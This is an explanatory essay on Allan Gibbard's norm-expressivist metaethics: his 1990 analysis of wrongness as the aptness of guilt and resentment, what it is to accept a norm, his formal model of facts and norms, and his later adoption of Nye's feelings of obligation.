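# Moral judgment as accepting norms for guilt and resentment

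## What does Gibbard say we do when we call an act wrong?

Norm-expressivism is a theory about what people are doing when they make moral judgments. Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher at the University of Michigan, set it out in his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* and has revised it since. It belongs to metaethics, the part of moral philosophy that asks what it means to call an act wrong, rather than which acts are wrong. According to Gibbard, someone who calls an act wrong thinks, roughly, that it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for other people to resent that person for it. The theory depends heavily on the meaning of "makes sense", which Gibbard explains in an unusual way.

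### Expressing instead of describing

We usually explain what a sentence means by saying what would make it true. "The sun is shining" describes the weather, and it is true if the weather is that way. On this model, "stealing is wrong" describes stealing as having a property, wrongness, but it is hard to say what that property is. Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, takes up an argument from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. Two people can agree on every finding of empirical science and still disagree about whether, say, pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is mistaken need not have missed a fact of nature, misunderstood a word or made a logical error. Moore concluded that moral words stand for properties outside nature. Gibbard keeps the argument but cannot believe that such properties exist.

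Expressivists explain the meaning of a moral sentence by identifying the state of mind that a speaker expresses with it, rather than starting from a fact that the sentence describes. Expressing a state of mind is different from reporting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) illustrates the difference with the weather. "I believe that the sun is shining" reports a belief and is about the speaker, while "The sun is shining" expresses the same belief and is about the sky. If a bright lamp outside the window has fooled the speaker, the first sentence is true and the second is false. Expressivists hold that "stealing is wrong" likewise expresses an attitude without describing the speaker's psychology. If moral sentences did describe it, then Ann, who condemns eating people, and Beth, a committed cannibal, would each be describing her own attitude correctly,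 and it would be hard to say what they were arguing about.

A. J. Ayer gave the best-known early version of the view. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he compared "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" with "You stole that money" spoken in a tone of horror. On his account, the word "wrongly" expresses the speaker's disapproval, much as an exclamation mark would, and adds no information.

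Ordinary moral talk fits badly with the view that calling an act wrong vents a feeling. People make moral judgments in every mood, and in no particular mood, and these judgments don't seem to share a common feeling. People also use "wrong" in sentences that vent no feeling. Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, gives the standard example. Killing is wrong; if killing is wrong, then paying someone to kill is wrong; so paying someone to kill is wrong. This argument is valid. But a person can accept the second premise without any hostility to killing. So if "wrong" means the feeling it vents, the word changes its meaning between the two premises, and the argument is no longer valid.

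Gibbard's repair is to treat a moral judgment as ruling out combinations of a complete set of norms with a complete way the facts might be. The first premise rules out every combination on which killing is not wrong. The second rules out those on which killing is wrong and paying for it is not. Together they rule out every combination on which paying for it is not wrong, which is all the conclusion rules out. Sinnott-Armstrong grants that this works as far as it goes. But he objects that the same method could be applied to statements about causes, with causal laws in place of norms, and nobody would take that to show that causal statements merely express attitudes. He is right, so whatever makes the theory expressivist has to lie in the state of mind of accepting a norm. Gibbard holds that accepting a norm involves a tendency to be guided by it.

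In 1990 Gibbard also denied that such judgments state matters of fact, truly or falsely. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), he treats calling a claim true as mainly a matter of agreeing with it, and in that sense he now accepts many normative claims as true. He still denies that they work by representing part of reality.

### The formula of 1990

Gibbard writes in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (p. 42) that what someone does is wrong "if and only if it is rational for him to feel guilty" over it and rational for other people to resent him over it (quoted in Darwall 2022, *A Gibbardian Account of (Narrow) Moral Concepts*).

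Gibbard uses "rational" interchangeably with "makes sense" and "warranted". A feeling is rational in this sense when its object warrants it, whether or not the person is clever or gains by feeling it. Guilt here means the painful feeling a person has about his own act, not a court's finding. Resentment is anger at someone for what he did. Darwall points out that strictly speaking only victims, and those who identify with them, resent an act, while anybody may blame the person who did it. In Gibbard's formula, resentment has to mean the broader anger that both victims and onlookers can feel.

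As it stands, the formula ties wrongness too tightly to blame, since people sometimes do wrong and have a good excuse. Gibbard makes room for this three pages later, where the standards that settle what is wrong are ones that make a person blameworthy for a violation only prima facie, that is, unless something excuses him. (He later replaced guilt and resentment in the formula with a forward-looking feeling of obligation.)

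The formula combines a general notion, aptness, with two particular feelings, guilt and resentment. Only aptness gets an expressivist treatment. Gibbard explains what it is to *judge* a feeling apt, not what it is for a feeling to *be* apt. To judge a feeling apt is to accept norms that permit it, where a norm is a rule or prescription that permits, requires or forbids something in given circumstances. So a person who thinks a theft was wrong accepts norms that permit the thief to feel guilty and others to resent him. Guilt and resentment are psychological states, as fear is, and their role in the formula is to make the judgment a moral one.

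The same construction yields a different concept when the attitude changes. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, a talk at MIT, Gibbard (2009) says that to call an action admirable is to say that admiring it is warranted, and to call a claim credible is to say that believing it is warranted. Belief in natural selection, he observes, is warranted for people today given their evidence, but would not have been warranted for David Hume given his. Someone who says so expresses something like a plan to believe in natural selection if one has today's evidence, and not to if one has Hume's. (By then Gibbard preferred the word "plan" for what the 1990 book called accepting a system of norms.) Credibility is a useful case because belief is not an emotion, so finding a theory credible is clearly not a matter of having a warm feeling about it. Yet the notion of warrant in "credible" is the same one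 Gibbard uses to explain "wrong".

Nye (2022), in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, argues for this account of "wrong" from the variety of things that people have sincerely thought wrong. They include harming others and failing to help them, but also sexual practices, breaches of etiquette, cloning, neglect of religious observances, and uttering the sounds that make up a curse word. No descriptive feature is common to them all. And "wrong" can't simply mean "fails to maximize happiness", because then anyone who rejected utilitarianism would be contradicting herself, when in fact she has a substantive disagreement with the utilitarian. The people who condemn these things do seem to share the thought that such acts befit guilt and anger.

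Against the view that "wrong" cannot be explained in other terms, Nye argues that the analysis explains why moral judgments behave like other judgments about which attitudes are fitting. In each case, people can coherently disagree about a huge range of objects, they try to settle the matter by argument, and their verdict directly affects the attitude. The argument is strong against rival definitions but does less to show that guilt and anger are exactly the right feelings. It also depends on our being able to say what guilt is without mentioning wrongness, which many philosophers doubt.

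### Morality in the narrow sense

Gibbard means the formula to apply only to morality in a narrow sense, which concerns right and wrong, duty and blame. In the wide sense, morality is "simply practical rationality in the fullest sense" and includes every question about how to live, such as whether to change careers. Narrow moral verdicts are only some of the considerations that bear on what to do. A man who walks into a storm without a coat has been silly, perhaps imprudent, but on Gibbard's view he has not done wrong, because he has no cause to feel guilty and nobody has cause to resent him.

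Darwall has a good example to show that there is a real distinction between what is morally best and what is morally required. Someone could bring about a great good for others by making a very great sacrifice. Two philosophers agree that doing so would be morally best. One, a strict consequentialist, holds that it is therefore required of her. The other holds that so great a sacrifice leaves her free to decline. Neither is misusing words, and since they agree about what the moral reasons favour, they must disagree about something else. On Gibbard's formula, they disagree about whether she would be to blame if she declined without any excuse.

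### Where the idea comes from

In his 2022 reply, Gibbard recalls that he thought he was drawing the account from John Stuart Mill and Richard Brandt. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill (1863) says that we call an act wrong only if we mean that the person ought to be punished for it somehow, if not by law then "by the opinion of his fellow creatures", and failing that by "the reproaches of his own conscience". The last two penalties are close to Gibbard's resentment and guilt. Mill, too, uses the point to mark off morality, which he distinguishes from mere expediency by the thought of deserved punishment. He notes that we wish people would do some things, and admire them for doing them, without thinking them bound to do them. A duty, he says, may be exacted from a person like a debt.

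Nye cites the American moral philosopher Brandt's 1959 description of seeing someone in trouble and feeling that one "just can't" leave. That feeling is about a future act, and Nye reads both Mill and Brandt as closer to Gibbard's later formula than to his first.

The two-part pattern comes from the philosopher A. C. Ewing, who proposed in 1939 that to be blameworthy is to be someone it is fitting to blame. He hoped to explain other evaluative ideas the same way. The philosopher D'Arms traces this family of theories back to Franz Brentano in 1889. Gibbard added the expressivist account of fittingness.

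The classic study of resentment is Strawson's (1962) lecture to the British Academy, *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson asks his audience to imagine that someone treads on their hand. The pain may be the same whether the person did it by accident while trying to help or out of contempt, but the contempt brings a resentment that the accident does not. Resentment responds more to the attitude a person shows than to the damage. Strawson then looks at how people talk each other out of it. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" remove the reason to resent the man for this act, but still treat him as someone who can properly be resented. "He's only a child" invites people to stop regarding him as someone to resent at all. These pleas are all reasons for thinking resentment out of place, and Gibbard thinks moral discussion consists of giving and weighing such reasons. Strawson himself was not defining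 "wrong" and was not an expressivist.

### A slice of cake

In the Tanner Lectures, Gibbard gives the example of hoping to have a certain piece of cake and feeling a flash of resentment when someone else takes it. He then reflects that she had as much right to take it as he did, so he has no cause for resentment, and this thought may make the feeling subside. If it does not, and he complains, the others present may correct him.

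Gibbard speculates that natural selection could have favoured a human capacity to control feelings by putting thoughts into words and talking with others. Resentment tends to lead to punishment, and a creature that lashed out over every small loss would fare badly among its fellows. Our control over feelings is limited, since nobody can simply choose to stop resenting a person, and Gibbard admits that "plans" for feelings sound artificial. He claims only that the judgment "resentment is not warranted here" acts much as a plan not to resent would.

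For Ayer, saying "she was wrong to take it" would have expressed his flash of resentment. Gibbard distinguishes the resentment from the judgment about whether it is warranted, and here the two conflict. Even if he had resented her all evening, he still would not have thought she had done wrong.

The example shows feeling without judgment, but judgment without feeling is just as familiar. Suppose the hosts had promised that slice to a child, and the woman knew it. A guest who dislikes both cake and the child may agree that what she did was wrong and feel nothing. The norms he accepts permit resentment but don't require it. As Nye observes, it may be fitting for other people to feel no anger over a blameworthy act, especially a slight one. The judgment doesn't consist in the feeling, even if feelings usually cause such judgments. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that they do, and Gibbard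 opens the same lecture with his work.

So the guest can judge without feeling anything at the time. He has presumably felt guilt and resentment on other occasions, though, and knows from experience what he is calling apt. The formula concerns guilt felt by the person who acted and resentment felt by everyone else, and it leaves open whether the judge must be capable of these feelings. For Gibbard, a norm that someone accepts guides him, and it is not obvious what a norm for guilt and resentment could guide in a person who never had either. Perhaps such a person could still hold views on when they are apt in others, as a teetotaller can hold views on when a toast is in order.

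## What is it to accept a norm?

A guest who thinks the woman was wrong to take the child's slice accepts norms that permit her to feel guilty and others to resent her. In 1990 Gibbard defined accepting a norm by its effects. It is "whatever psychic state, if any, gives rise to this syndrome", as Sinnott-Armstrong quotes him, and the syndrome consists of avowing the norm in discussion and being guided by it. (Gibbard means the "if any": he has doubts about whether there is such a state.)

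### Talking it over

People often discuss situations they are not in. They ask what a friend should have said to her landlord, or whether the neighbours had reason to be angry. Gibbard calls this normative discussion. Morris (2010), in *On the Importance of Conversation*, quotes his remark that conversation is "far more than a carrier of information", because people use it to work out how to live and how to feel. To accept a norm is partly to be disposed to avow it in such discussion when not censoring oneself. An employee who praises long hours in front of his manager may not accept any norm in favour of them.

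Discussion changes what people are disposed to avow, because they pick up views from one another and demand consistency. Suppose a guest says the woman deserves resentment for taking the last slice, and another guest reminds him that he took the last slice on Tuesday and laughed about it. He can withdraw the charge, admit that he deserved resentment too, or find a difference between the cases. Perhaps she knew about the child, while he had no reason to think anyone wanted his slice. Whichever he does, he ends up with a norm that covers more than one case, and he can demand the same consistency from his critic.

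Gibbard thinks people put up with this for a practical reason. If someone contradicts himself freely, others stop taking him seriously, and he loses the benefits of discussion. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that people go on talking to inconsistent bosses and friends, and that some politicians seem to need inconsistent views. He is right that inconsistent people don't always lose these benefits, so the loss can't be all that is wrong with inconsistency. But as an account of how groups come to share norms, Gibbard's claim requires only that the loss be common.

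Accepting a norm also involves what Gibbard calls normative governance, the influence of these discussions on what people do, think and feel when they later face a similar situation. In one of Sinnott-Armstrong's examples, a norm governs friends who discuss famine relief, conclude that they ought to contribute, and for that reason contribute when the next famine comes. In another, a woman smokes out of habit, so a norm that permits smoking does not govern her, even if she would avow one.

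### Milgram's subjects

People also follow norms that they would not defend. Gibbard's main example comes from the obedience experiments that the social psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. Pigden and Gillet's *Milgram, Method and Morality* describes how Milgram recruited volunteers through the New Haven papers for what was officially a study of learning and memory. He paid them four dollars plus fifty cents for carfare, which most of them could easily have given back. Each volunteer was told to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The volunteer did not know that the shocks were fake and the other man was an actor. When the actor protested, the experimenter calmly told the volunteer to go on. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 men continued to the last switch, at 450 volts.

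On Gibbard's reading, the typical subject who continues thinks it makes no sense to cooperate, because the norms he accepts as having most weight in his situation forbid it. But he has also internalized norms about being cooperative and doing as one is asked. He accepts those norms in ordinary life, though he does not accept that they outweigh another man's screams. They still move him, and Gibbard says that he is in their grip. The conflict is therefore between norms, rather than between principle and appetite.

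This reading depends on what the subject would say away from the laboratory. If he would say that anyone in that position ought to stop, then he did not accept the norm he followed. Another subject might insist a week later that science needed the results and that he had been right to continue. He probably did accept the norm by Gibbard's definition, so he is not an example of someone in the grip of a norm. *Obedience without orders* supports one part of the reading. It describes a participant who completed the experiment although nobody gave him a direct order, and it explains his obedience by the implicit demands of the system he was in. We would expect an internalized norm of cooperation to work this way, since it doesn't need a command to trigger it. But the case does not show that he rejected the norm on reflection.

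Gibbard thinks that accepting a norm requires language but being in the grip of one does not, so a dog can be in the grip of a norm. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in an abstract in Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), suggests that being in the grip of a norm ranges from bare motivational tendencies to much more sophisticated ways of guiding action. Milgram's subjects were presumably near the sophisticated end, because a person has to understand a lot about a situation to feel that walking out would be rude.

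### Why talk would govern anything

Gibbard offers an evolutionary conjecture to explain why a conclusion reached in conversation should affect people's later behaviour. Our ancestors lived in groups whose members did better if they could coordinate, for example on how to share meat. Language let them settle such matters in advance, but this was useful only if it influenced what they did when the time came. So if natural selection favoured the capacity for such discussion, it must also have favoured a tendency to be governed by the outcome. The same reasoning explains the pressure towards agreement, since a rule for sharing meat is of little use if half the group accepts a different one.

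It also explains why there should be norms for feelings. The quarrel continues if the man who took too much thinks he has no cause for guilt while everyone else thinks anger is in order, but if they agree, his guilt can placate their anger. Gibbard (2009), in *Evolving Moral Knowledge*, adds that language and the inherited capacity for it changed together over thousands of generations, so people need not have had language before they began to use it in this way.

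More recent work follows similar lines. *Normative evolutionary pragmatics* starts from the fact that humans use language to coordinate future activities, often far in advance. Other primates do not, so their interactions remain comparatively simple and short-term. *Coordination in Social Learning* holds that social norms emerged to coordinate many complex activities, including social learning. These proposals make it more plausible that norms and language developed together, but they don't show that accepting a norm is a single psychological state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that researchers in this field feel free to posit mechanisms that are little like beliefs, desires or conscious deliberation. These researchers may well find that several mechanisms are involved where Gibbard posits one.

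### The betting income

In his most serious objection, Sinnott-Armstrong says he can conclude that he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authorities. But if he is sure that nobody will catch him and that he won't feel guilty, he may have no motive to report it. If accepting a norm implies being governed by it, he has not accepted this one, although he sincerely believes he ought to report the money.

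If avowal is enough for acceptance, the theory is not distinctively expressivist, since even philosophers who think that moral judgments describe facts can agree that people tend to avow the judgments they hold. Avowal alone is also a poor test of acceptance. Sinnott-Armstrong's students often avow extreme libertarianism just to see whether they can defend it. Gibbard could say that they are not sincere, but it is hard to explain sincerity here except as avowing what one really accepts.

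Gibbard first handled such cases by dividing the mind. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003) he wrote that if he could defy a bully but doesn't, some part of him doesn't really think he ought to. By 2009 he had conceded that tying belief to action so closely might be indefensible. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon had described someone who dreads the result of a biopsy and doesn't call his doctor, even though he firmly believes that he must call this instant.

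Gibbard therefore returned to an idea from the 1990 book. He supposes that humans have a "normative control system". People think about a situation they might face, decide what to do in it, and often do it when the time comes. On this view, accepting a norm is being in a state that the system produces, and the state counts as acceptance because of what such states typically do. A person can therefore accept a norm and still break it when appetite, embarrassment or dread overwhelms the system. Gibbard's example is a man who gets drunk every Saturday night and regrets it for the rest of the week. Gibbard counts him as planning to stay sober, although in the ordinary sense he has no such plan, because he knows he will drink again next Saturday.

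This reply works well for the biopsy and the drinker, but the tax case is harder because nothing overwhelms the taxpayer. He just feels no pull towards reporting the money. Gibbard can still say he accepts the norm if his conclusion is the kind of state that usually guides him, just as a smoke alarm that fails to go off is still a smoke alarm. But the reply gets weaker as the failures multiply. If someone's moral conclusions never moved him at all, there would be little reason to say he had a normative control system.

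The looser account is also easier for Gibbard's opponents to accept. Sinnott-Armstrong pointed out that they can agree that moral beliefs usually cause both avowal and motivation, and Gibbard grants that a philosopher who believes in non-natural moral facts could copy his description of what these states do. He answers that such a philosopher must still explain what the beliefs are about, whereas we understand planning to leave at noon without supposing any strange facts. This reply works against believers in non-natural facts, but not against someone who thinks that moral beliefs are about ordinary natural facts and usually motivate people. Against that view, Gibbard has to rely on Moore's argument that people can agree on all the natural facts and still disagree morally.

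### Pairs of facts and norms

To model what someone who accepts a norm believes, Gibbard uses the same combinations of norms and facts that explained why the argument about paying for a killing is valid. Each combination is a pair (*w*, *N*), where *w* is a complete way the facts might be and *N* is a complete system of norms. For any circumstances a person could be in, *N* settles whether each act or feeling is required, optional or forbidden. Because norms can conflict, *N* also ranks them. Gibbard represents a statement by the set of pairs at which it holds, and to believe the statement is to rule out all the other pairs. Whether a purely factual statement holds depends only on *w*.

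Now take "taking the cake was wrong", and assume that the woman had no excuse. By the formula of 1990, it holds at the pairs in this set:

{(*w*, *N*) : in *w* she took the cake, and *N* permits her guilt and others' resentment in the circumstances of *w*}

A small example has three systems of norms and two ways the facts might be, *w*₁ and *w*₂. In both, she took the last slice without asking.

- In *w*₁ the hosts had promised the slice to a child, and she knew it. In *w*₂ they had not promised it to anybody.
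- *N*₁ permits guilt and resentment over a slice of cake only if the taker knew that the hosts had promised it to someone else.
- *N*₂ forbids guilt and resentment over cake altogether.
- *N*₃ permits them whenever somebody takes the last slice without asking.

The last column of the table gives the results for the conditional "If taking the cake was wrong, then the hosts had promised it to someone."

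| Pair | "Taking the cake was wrong" | The conditional |
|---|---|---|
| (*w*₁, *N*₁) | holds | holds |
| (*w*₁, *N*₂) | does not hold | holds |
| (*w*₁, *N*₃) | holds | holds |
| (*w*₂, *N*₁) | does not hold | holds |
| (*w*₂, *N*₂) | does not hold | holds |
| (*w*₂, *N*₃) | holds | does not hold |

The conditional fails only at (*w*₂, *N*₃), where taking the cake was wrong although the hosts had promised it to nobody. To accept the conditional, a guest only has to rule out that pair. He doesn't have to condemn the woman, know what the hosts promised, or decide between *N*₁ and *N*₂. If he then learns that the hosts made no promise, he can rule out the three pairs that contain *w*₁, which leaves (*w*₂, *N*₁) and (*w*₂, *N*₂). She did nothing wrong at either of them, so he must conclude that taking the cake was not wrong, even though he still hasn't decided which norms are right. "Wrong"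 makes the same contribution inside the conditional as it does alone, and he doesn't need to feel anything to reason this way.

No real person has a complete system of norms or an opinion on every fact, so Gibbard considers all the ways in which someone's present state of mind could be consistently completed. Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, states the principle that a person is committed to whatever holds in every such completion. The table also simplifies the word "if" by treating the conditional as "either taking the cake was not wrong, or the hosts had promised it to someone". Gibbard thinks that an everyday conditional expresses high confidence in one thing given another.

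### Permitted or required?

In the table, "apt" means permitted. In 1990 Gibbard did not consistently use "rational" in this permissive sense. Sinnott-Armstrong finds one passage where Gibbard says that "rational" is permissive and not obliging, and others where calling something rational means recommending it, or accepting norms that prescribe it. By 2009 Gibbard uses "warranted" for the permissive notion and "ought" or "must" for the mandatory one. Each notion can be defined in terms of the other. In the Tanner Lectures, Gibbard says that a person ought to do something when it is okay to do it and not okay not to.

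Whether "apt" means "permitted" or "required" affects which acts the formula counts as wrong. Imagine a driver who, through no fault of his own, hits a child who has run into the road. Many people would think it all right for him to feel guilty and all right for him not to. So if wrongness required only that guilt be permitted, these people would have to say that he did wrong. The formula avoids this only because it also requires resentment to be apt, and they would think resentment out of place. If "apt" meant "required", the guilt condition alone would clear the driver, since these people don't think he has to feel guilty. But then everyone would have to resent every wrong they heard about, which is absurd. So the permissive reading suits resentment, while there is something to be said for the mandatory reading of guilt. When Gibbard later explained wrongness by an aversion felt before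 acting, he used the mandatory notion and said that the person *ought* to feel it.

The permissive reading also makes governance harder to detect. A norm that forbids resentment has an obvious effect, since it works against the feeling when it arises, but a norm that merely permits resentment doesn't produce any. Someone who accepts the permissive norm will not criticize himself for being resentful, and he may defend other people who are, but if he feels no resentment, his behaviour may give no sign of the norm.

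### From norms to plans

In *Thinking How to Live*, Gibbard rebuilt his account using plans in place of norms. His first slogan was that believing "I must leave at noon" amounts to planning to leave at noon. The complete system *N* becomes a "hyperplan", which permits or forbids each option in every choice anyone could conceivably face. Using hyperplans would not change the table.

A person can't literally plan what somebody else will do. So when a guest thinks the woman ought to leave the slice alone, Gibbard takes him to be planning for a hypothetical case, roughly "if in her shoes, leave it". Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, explains why being in her shoes has to include being her. In his example, Jeremy and Alice consider whether a thirsty man should take a drink. Jeremy plans to take one if in the man's shoes, and Alice plans not to. If each planned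 only for themselves in that situation, both could carry out their plans and they wouldn't disagree. But if each plans for being that very man, with his mental constitution as well as his thirst, their plans conflict, as they should.

Yalcin (2022), in *Modeling with Hyperplans*, raises a different problem with plans. In his example, he decides to walk to a couch and plans to start with his left foot. He doesn't think he ought to start with the left, because the right would do just as well. So planning to do something can't be the same as thinking one ought to do it.

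In his *Reply to Commentators*, Gibbard agrees that there are two stages. First a person settles which options to permit himself, and then, if more than one is left, he picks. Only the first stage is normative judgment. Gibbard had meant "plan" to cover only that stage, but the word needed so many disclaimers that he gave it up. He now speaks of permitting oneself an act, requiring it of oneself or forbidding it to oneself. To believe an act permissible is to permit it to oneself, and to believe that one must do it is to require it of oneself. For judgments about other people, he keeps a formulation from 2006, on which someone who believes that another person ought to do something requires the same act of himself, "for the hypothetical case of forthwith being in that person's precise situation".

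Gibbard identifies permitting, requiring and forbidding by the part they play in leading a person to act. Someone who has forbidden himself an option, for example, normally acts on one of those that remain. This account answers the suspicion that permitting oneself an act is just believing it permissible, which would leave nothing explained. Gibbard points out that Ayer faced the same suspicion about approving of something and believing it good. Ayer could answer that favouring a thing involves a tendency to promote it, which we can describe without using the word "good". Gibbard's account seems right for acts, which people choose.

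### Planning a feeling

Feelings are more difficult, because people don't choose them. A person who plans an action settles in advance how to respond to a situation, then carries out the plan by choosing when the situation comes. For Gibbard, planning a feeling involves the first step but not the second. Instead of being chosen, feelings respond somewhat to judgments about whether they are warranted. The same is true of belief. A woman planning a picnic can't choose to believe that it will be sunny, but she can settle beforehand which forecasts she would trust, and if one of them predicts sun, she will generally believe it.

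The response is unreliable, and a feeling can persist after the person judges it unwarranted. Blackburn (2022), in *Assessing Feelings*, recounts an example of Gibbard's. When young men began wearing their hair long in the 1960s, Gibbard felt disapproval. He asked himself whether anything was really wrong with it and concluded that nothing was. He was in the grip of a norm against long hair but did not accept it. His position was much the same as that of Milgram's subjects, except that the norm governed a feeling instead of an act.

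Talk of planning feelings is fair as the loose comparison Gibbard intends, but it makes Sinnott-Armstrong's objection more pressing. We can usually judge whether someone accepts a norm for acts by what he does as well as what he says. But norms for feelings only weakly govern what people feel, even when they sincerely accept those norms, so we have to rely more on what they avow. And on Gibbard's 1990 formula, calling an act wrong is entirely a matter of accepting norms for feelings.

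In the terms used in 2022, a guest who thinks the woman's guilt is apt permits himself to feel guilt for the hypothetical case of being her, having taken the slice and knowing what she knew. If he thinks the others' resentment is apt, he permits himself to feel resentment for the case of being one of them. Her exact situation includes her mental makeup, so he permits guilt as she would feel it, even if he would have taken the slice without hesitation.

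## Why did Gibbard replace guilt and resentment with feelings of obligation?

The woman who took the child's slice had no excuse, so anyone who thought her act wrong would also blame her. Gibbard noticed in 1990 that someone can judge an act wrong without blaming the person who did it. In a passage quoted by Nye (2009) in *Ethics, Fitting Attitudes, and Practical Reason*, he imagines speaking rudely, "in a paroxysm of grief", to a friend who has come to offer condolences. The rudeness was wrong, because it hurt the friend, who had done nothing to provoke it. But given the mourner's state, it may not make sense to blame him. If "wrong" meant that guilt and resentment were apt, nobody could consistently think both that the rudeness was wrong and that blaming the mourner made no sense.

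Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, accordingly distinguishes the judgment that an act is wrong, which is about the act, from the judgment that the agent is to blame, which is about the agent. Gibbard repaired the account in 1990 by defining wrongness through standards that people are to blame for violating unless something excuses them. The mourner broke a standard against hurting people who are trying to be kind, so what he did was wrong, even though his grief excuses him.

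The repair needs an account of excuses that does not rely on wrongness. An excuse is naturally defined as something that keeps a person from being to blame for a wrong act, but this is circular if "wrong" is itself explained by "excuse". Gibbard says in his *Reply to Commentators* that this problem can probably be solved. Mason (2023), who defends a version of the older analysis, offers a solution in *Morality and Blame*. He says that an excuse shows that a person was not responsible for a particular act, and that the conditions for being responsible are the same for good and bad acts. Someone who stumbles against a tap and floods her neighbour's cellar is not to blame, but she would also deserve no credit if the water had happened to put out a fire. Accident, innocent ignorance and duress can all be described this way without mentioning wrongness.

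Grief is a harder case. If it left the mourner unable to keep quiet, that is just a fact about his self-control. But perhaps he could have kept quiet with great effort, and then we have to ask how much effort other people can demand of someone in his state. That looks like a moral question.

### Judging before acting

Nye objects that people need a concept of wrongness above all when they are deciding what to do, but guilt and resentment are feelings about acts already done. Gibbard considers this objection more serious than the problem about excuses. In his example, if a reader thinks it would be wrong to razor an article out of a library journal, that thought should count against doing it before the journal is cut.

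Judging a feeling apt influences what people do through the motives that come with the feeling. Guilt moves people to make amends, and resentment moves them to punish. Nye argues that the 1990 theory therefore explains very well why someone who thinks herself blameworthy apologizes, but not why someone who thinks an act wrong refrains from it. Gibbard did mention standards that people use to rule out acts, so he clearly had deliberation in mind, but he lacked a feeling that motivates people before they act.

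Brandt once noticed a man slumped over the wheel of a car at the side of the road. He felt an impulse to stop, although he had nothing to gain by it, and a feeling that one "just can't" leave someone in trouble. Nye calls this a feeling of obligation. It resembles guilt, but it is an aversion to something one might do, in this case driving on. Mill seems to have had the same feeling in mind when he wrote of "a mass of feeling which must be broken through" before we can violate our own standard of right. Like guilt, a feeling of obligation can be misplaced. Nye gives the example of a woman who feels obligated not to leave an abusive partner, although she is thoroughly convinced that she is free to go.

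Nye therefore explains moral judgments by the aptness of this feeling, not by its presence. (His own word is "fitting".) He offers two analyses:

- **Moral reasons.** To judge that a fact is a moral reason for someone to do something is to judge that it counts in favour of her feeling obligated to do it.
- **Moral wrongness.** To judge that it is morally wrong for someone to do something is to judge that it is, on balance, apt for her to feel obligated not to do it.

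In the library, the fact that other readers will want the article is a moral reason to leave it where it is. If such reasons are strong enough that the reader must feel obligated not to cut it out, cutting it out is wrong. Nye uses "must" to mean that it would be unfitting for her not to have the feeling. He makes an exception for people who wouldn't do the thing anyway. Hardly anyone has to struggle against pushing a friend out of a window, and it isn't unfitting to feel nothing about it at the time. It is enough to be disposed to feel obligated if one's other motives for refraining should fail.

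On this account, the mourner should have felt obligated not to be rude before he spoke, but it is not apt afterwards for him to feel guilty or for others to resent him. Since "wrong" no longer depends on "excuse", Gibbard can also say without circularity that an excuse is whatever keeps someone from being to blame for a wrong act.

### The pill

A defender of the 1990 theory might reply that guilt can guide choices because people anticipate it. On this view, the reader leaves the journal alone because she knows she would otherwise feel guilty on the way home.

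Nye answers with an example in which you see someone who needs help, and you have a pill that would prevent you from feeling guilty if you didn't help. If you only wanted to avoid guilt, you could take the pill and walk on. But the feeling that you "just can't" leave her gives you no motive to take the pill, because it is an aversion to leaving her, and the pill wouldn't help you avoid that. In his dissertation, Nye adds a pill that would remove the feeling of obligation itself. Someone who wanted to get rid of an uncomfortable feeling might take it, but the feeling of obligation doesn't motivate you to take this pill either.

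A better reply on behalf of the 1990 theory is that the pill would stop you from feeling guilty, but guilt would still be apt, and you might care about that. If you want not to *deserve* guilt, you have a reason to help and no reason to take the pill. But this reply relies on an extra desire, which people could lack while still judging that an act is wrong. Nye's account doesn't need that desire, because the judgment tends to produce a feeling that already includes the motive.

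### Gibbard changes his mind

Gibbard changed his view in stages. In the Tanner Lectures of 2006, he keeps guilt and resentment but adds, at Nye's urging, a "guilt-tinged aversion" towards acts we might contemplate doing. For second thoughts about the 1990 theory, he refers readers to his paper *Moral feelings and moral concepts* (2006). By 2022, the new feeling had replaced guilt and resentment in his definition of wrongness. Gibbard now says that razoring out the article is wrong in the sense that one must feel obligated not to do it. He fully accepts what Nye says in his chapter, and he thinks "feelings of obligation" is a better name than his own.

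The lectures left open whether someone can coherently think that an act is wrong but that she has good enough reason to do it anyway. Nye thinks not, and by 2022 Gibbard agreed. Nye's argument begins with the point that feeling obligated to keep a promise includes being motivated to keep it, so whatever makes the feeling apt also makes the motive apt. He holds that whatever makes a motive apt is a reason to act on it. So if breaking the promise would be wrong, there is at least some reason to keep it.

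To show that the reason is conclusive, Nye needs to say how feelings of obligation differ from other motives. It can make sense to want some delicious food even when you shouldn't eat it because of its effect on your health, since the reasons against eating it don't make the desire unfitting. But he claims that reasons against an act do count against feeling obligated to do it. If you have to break a promise to save someone's life, for example, that counts against feeling obligated to keep the promise at all. So the feeling is fitting on balance only when the act is the one you have most reason to do.

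This is the weakest step in the argument. Nye considers a case, adapted from D'Arms and Jacobson, of a son whose mother is terrified of being put in a nursing home. He can't look after her himself, and the burden on the rest of the family is such that he has most reason to put her in the home. Yet we might think there was something wrong with him if he felt no obligation not to. Nye replies that lacking the feeling may be a sign of bad character without being unfitting. He adds that the fitting feeling here is compunction, a reluctance that falls short of feeling that one just can't do it. The two feelings probably do differ, but both can be tinged with guilt, and the son would find it hard to say which he had. Nye's fallback is that the son should feel an even stronger obligation to put her in the home.

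### Blame as a demand

Darwall continues to defend the older analysis, on which an act is wrong if there is reason to blame people who do it without an excuse. On his view, blame is more than a hostile feeling. To blame someone is implicitly to demand that he hold himself accountable for what he did, and to assume that one has the authority to demand it. Blame, as Darwall puts it, "comes with an RSVP". (He is talking about the attitude, not about saying anything. A hypocrite may have no business criticizing someone who is nevertheless to blame.)

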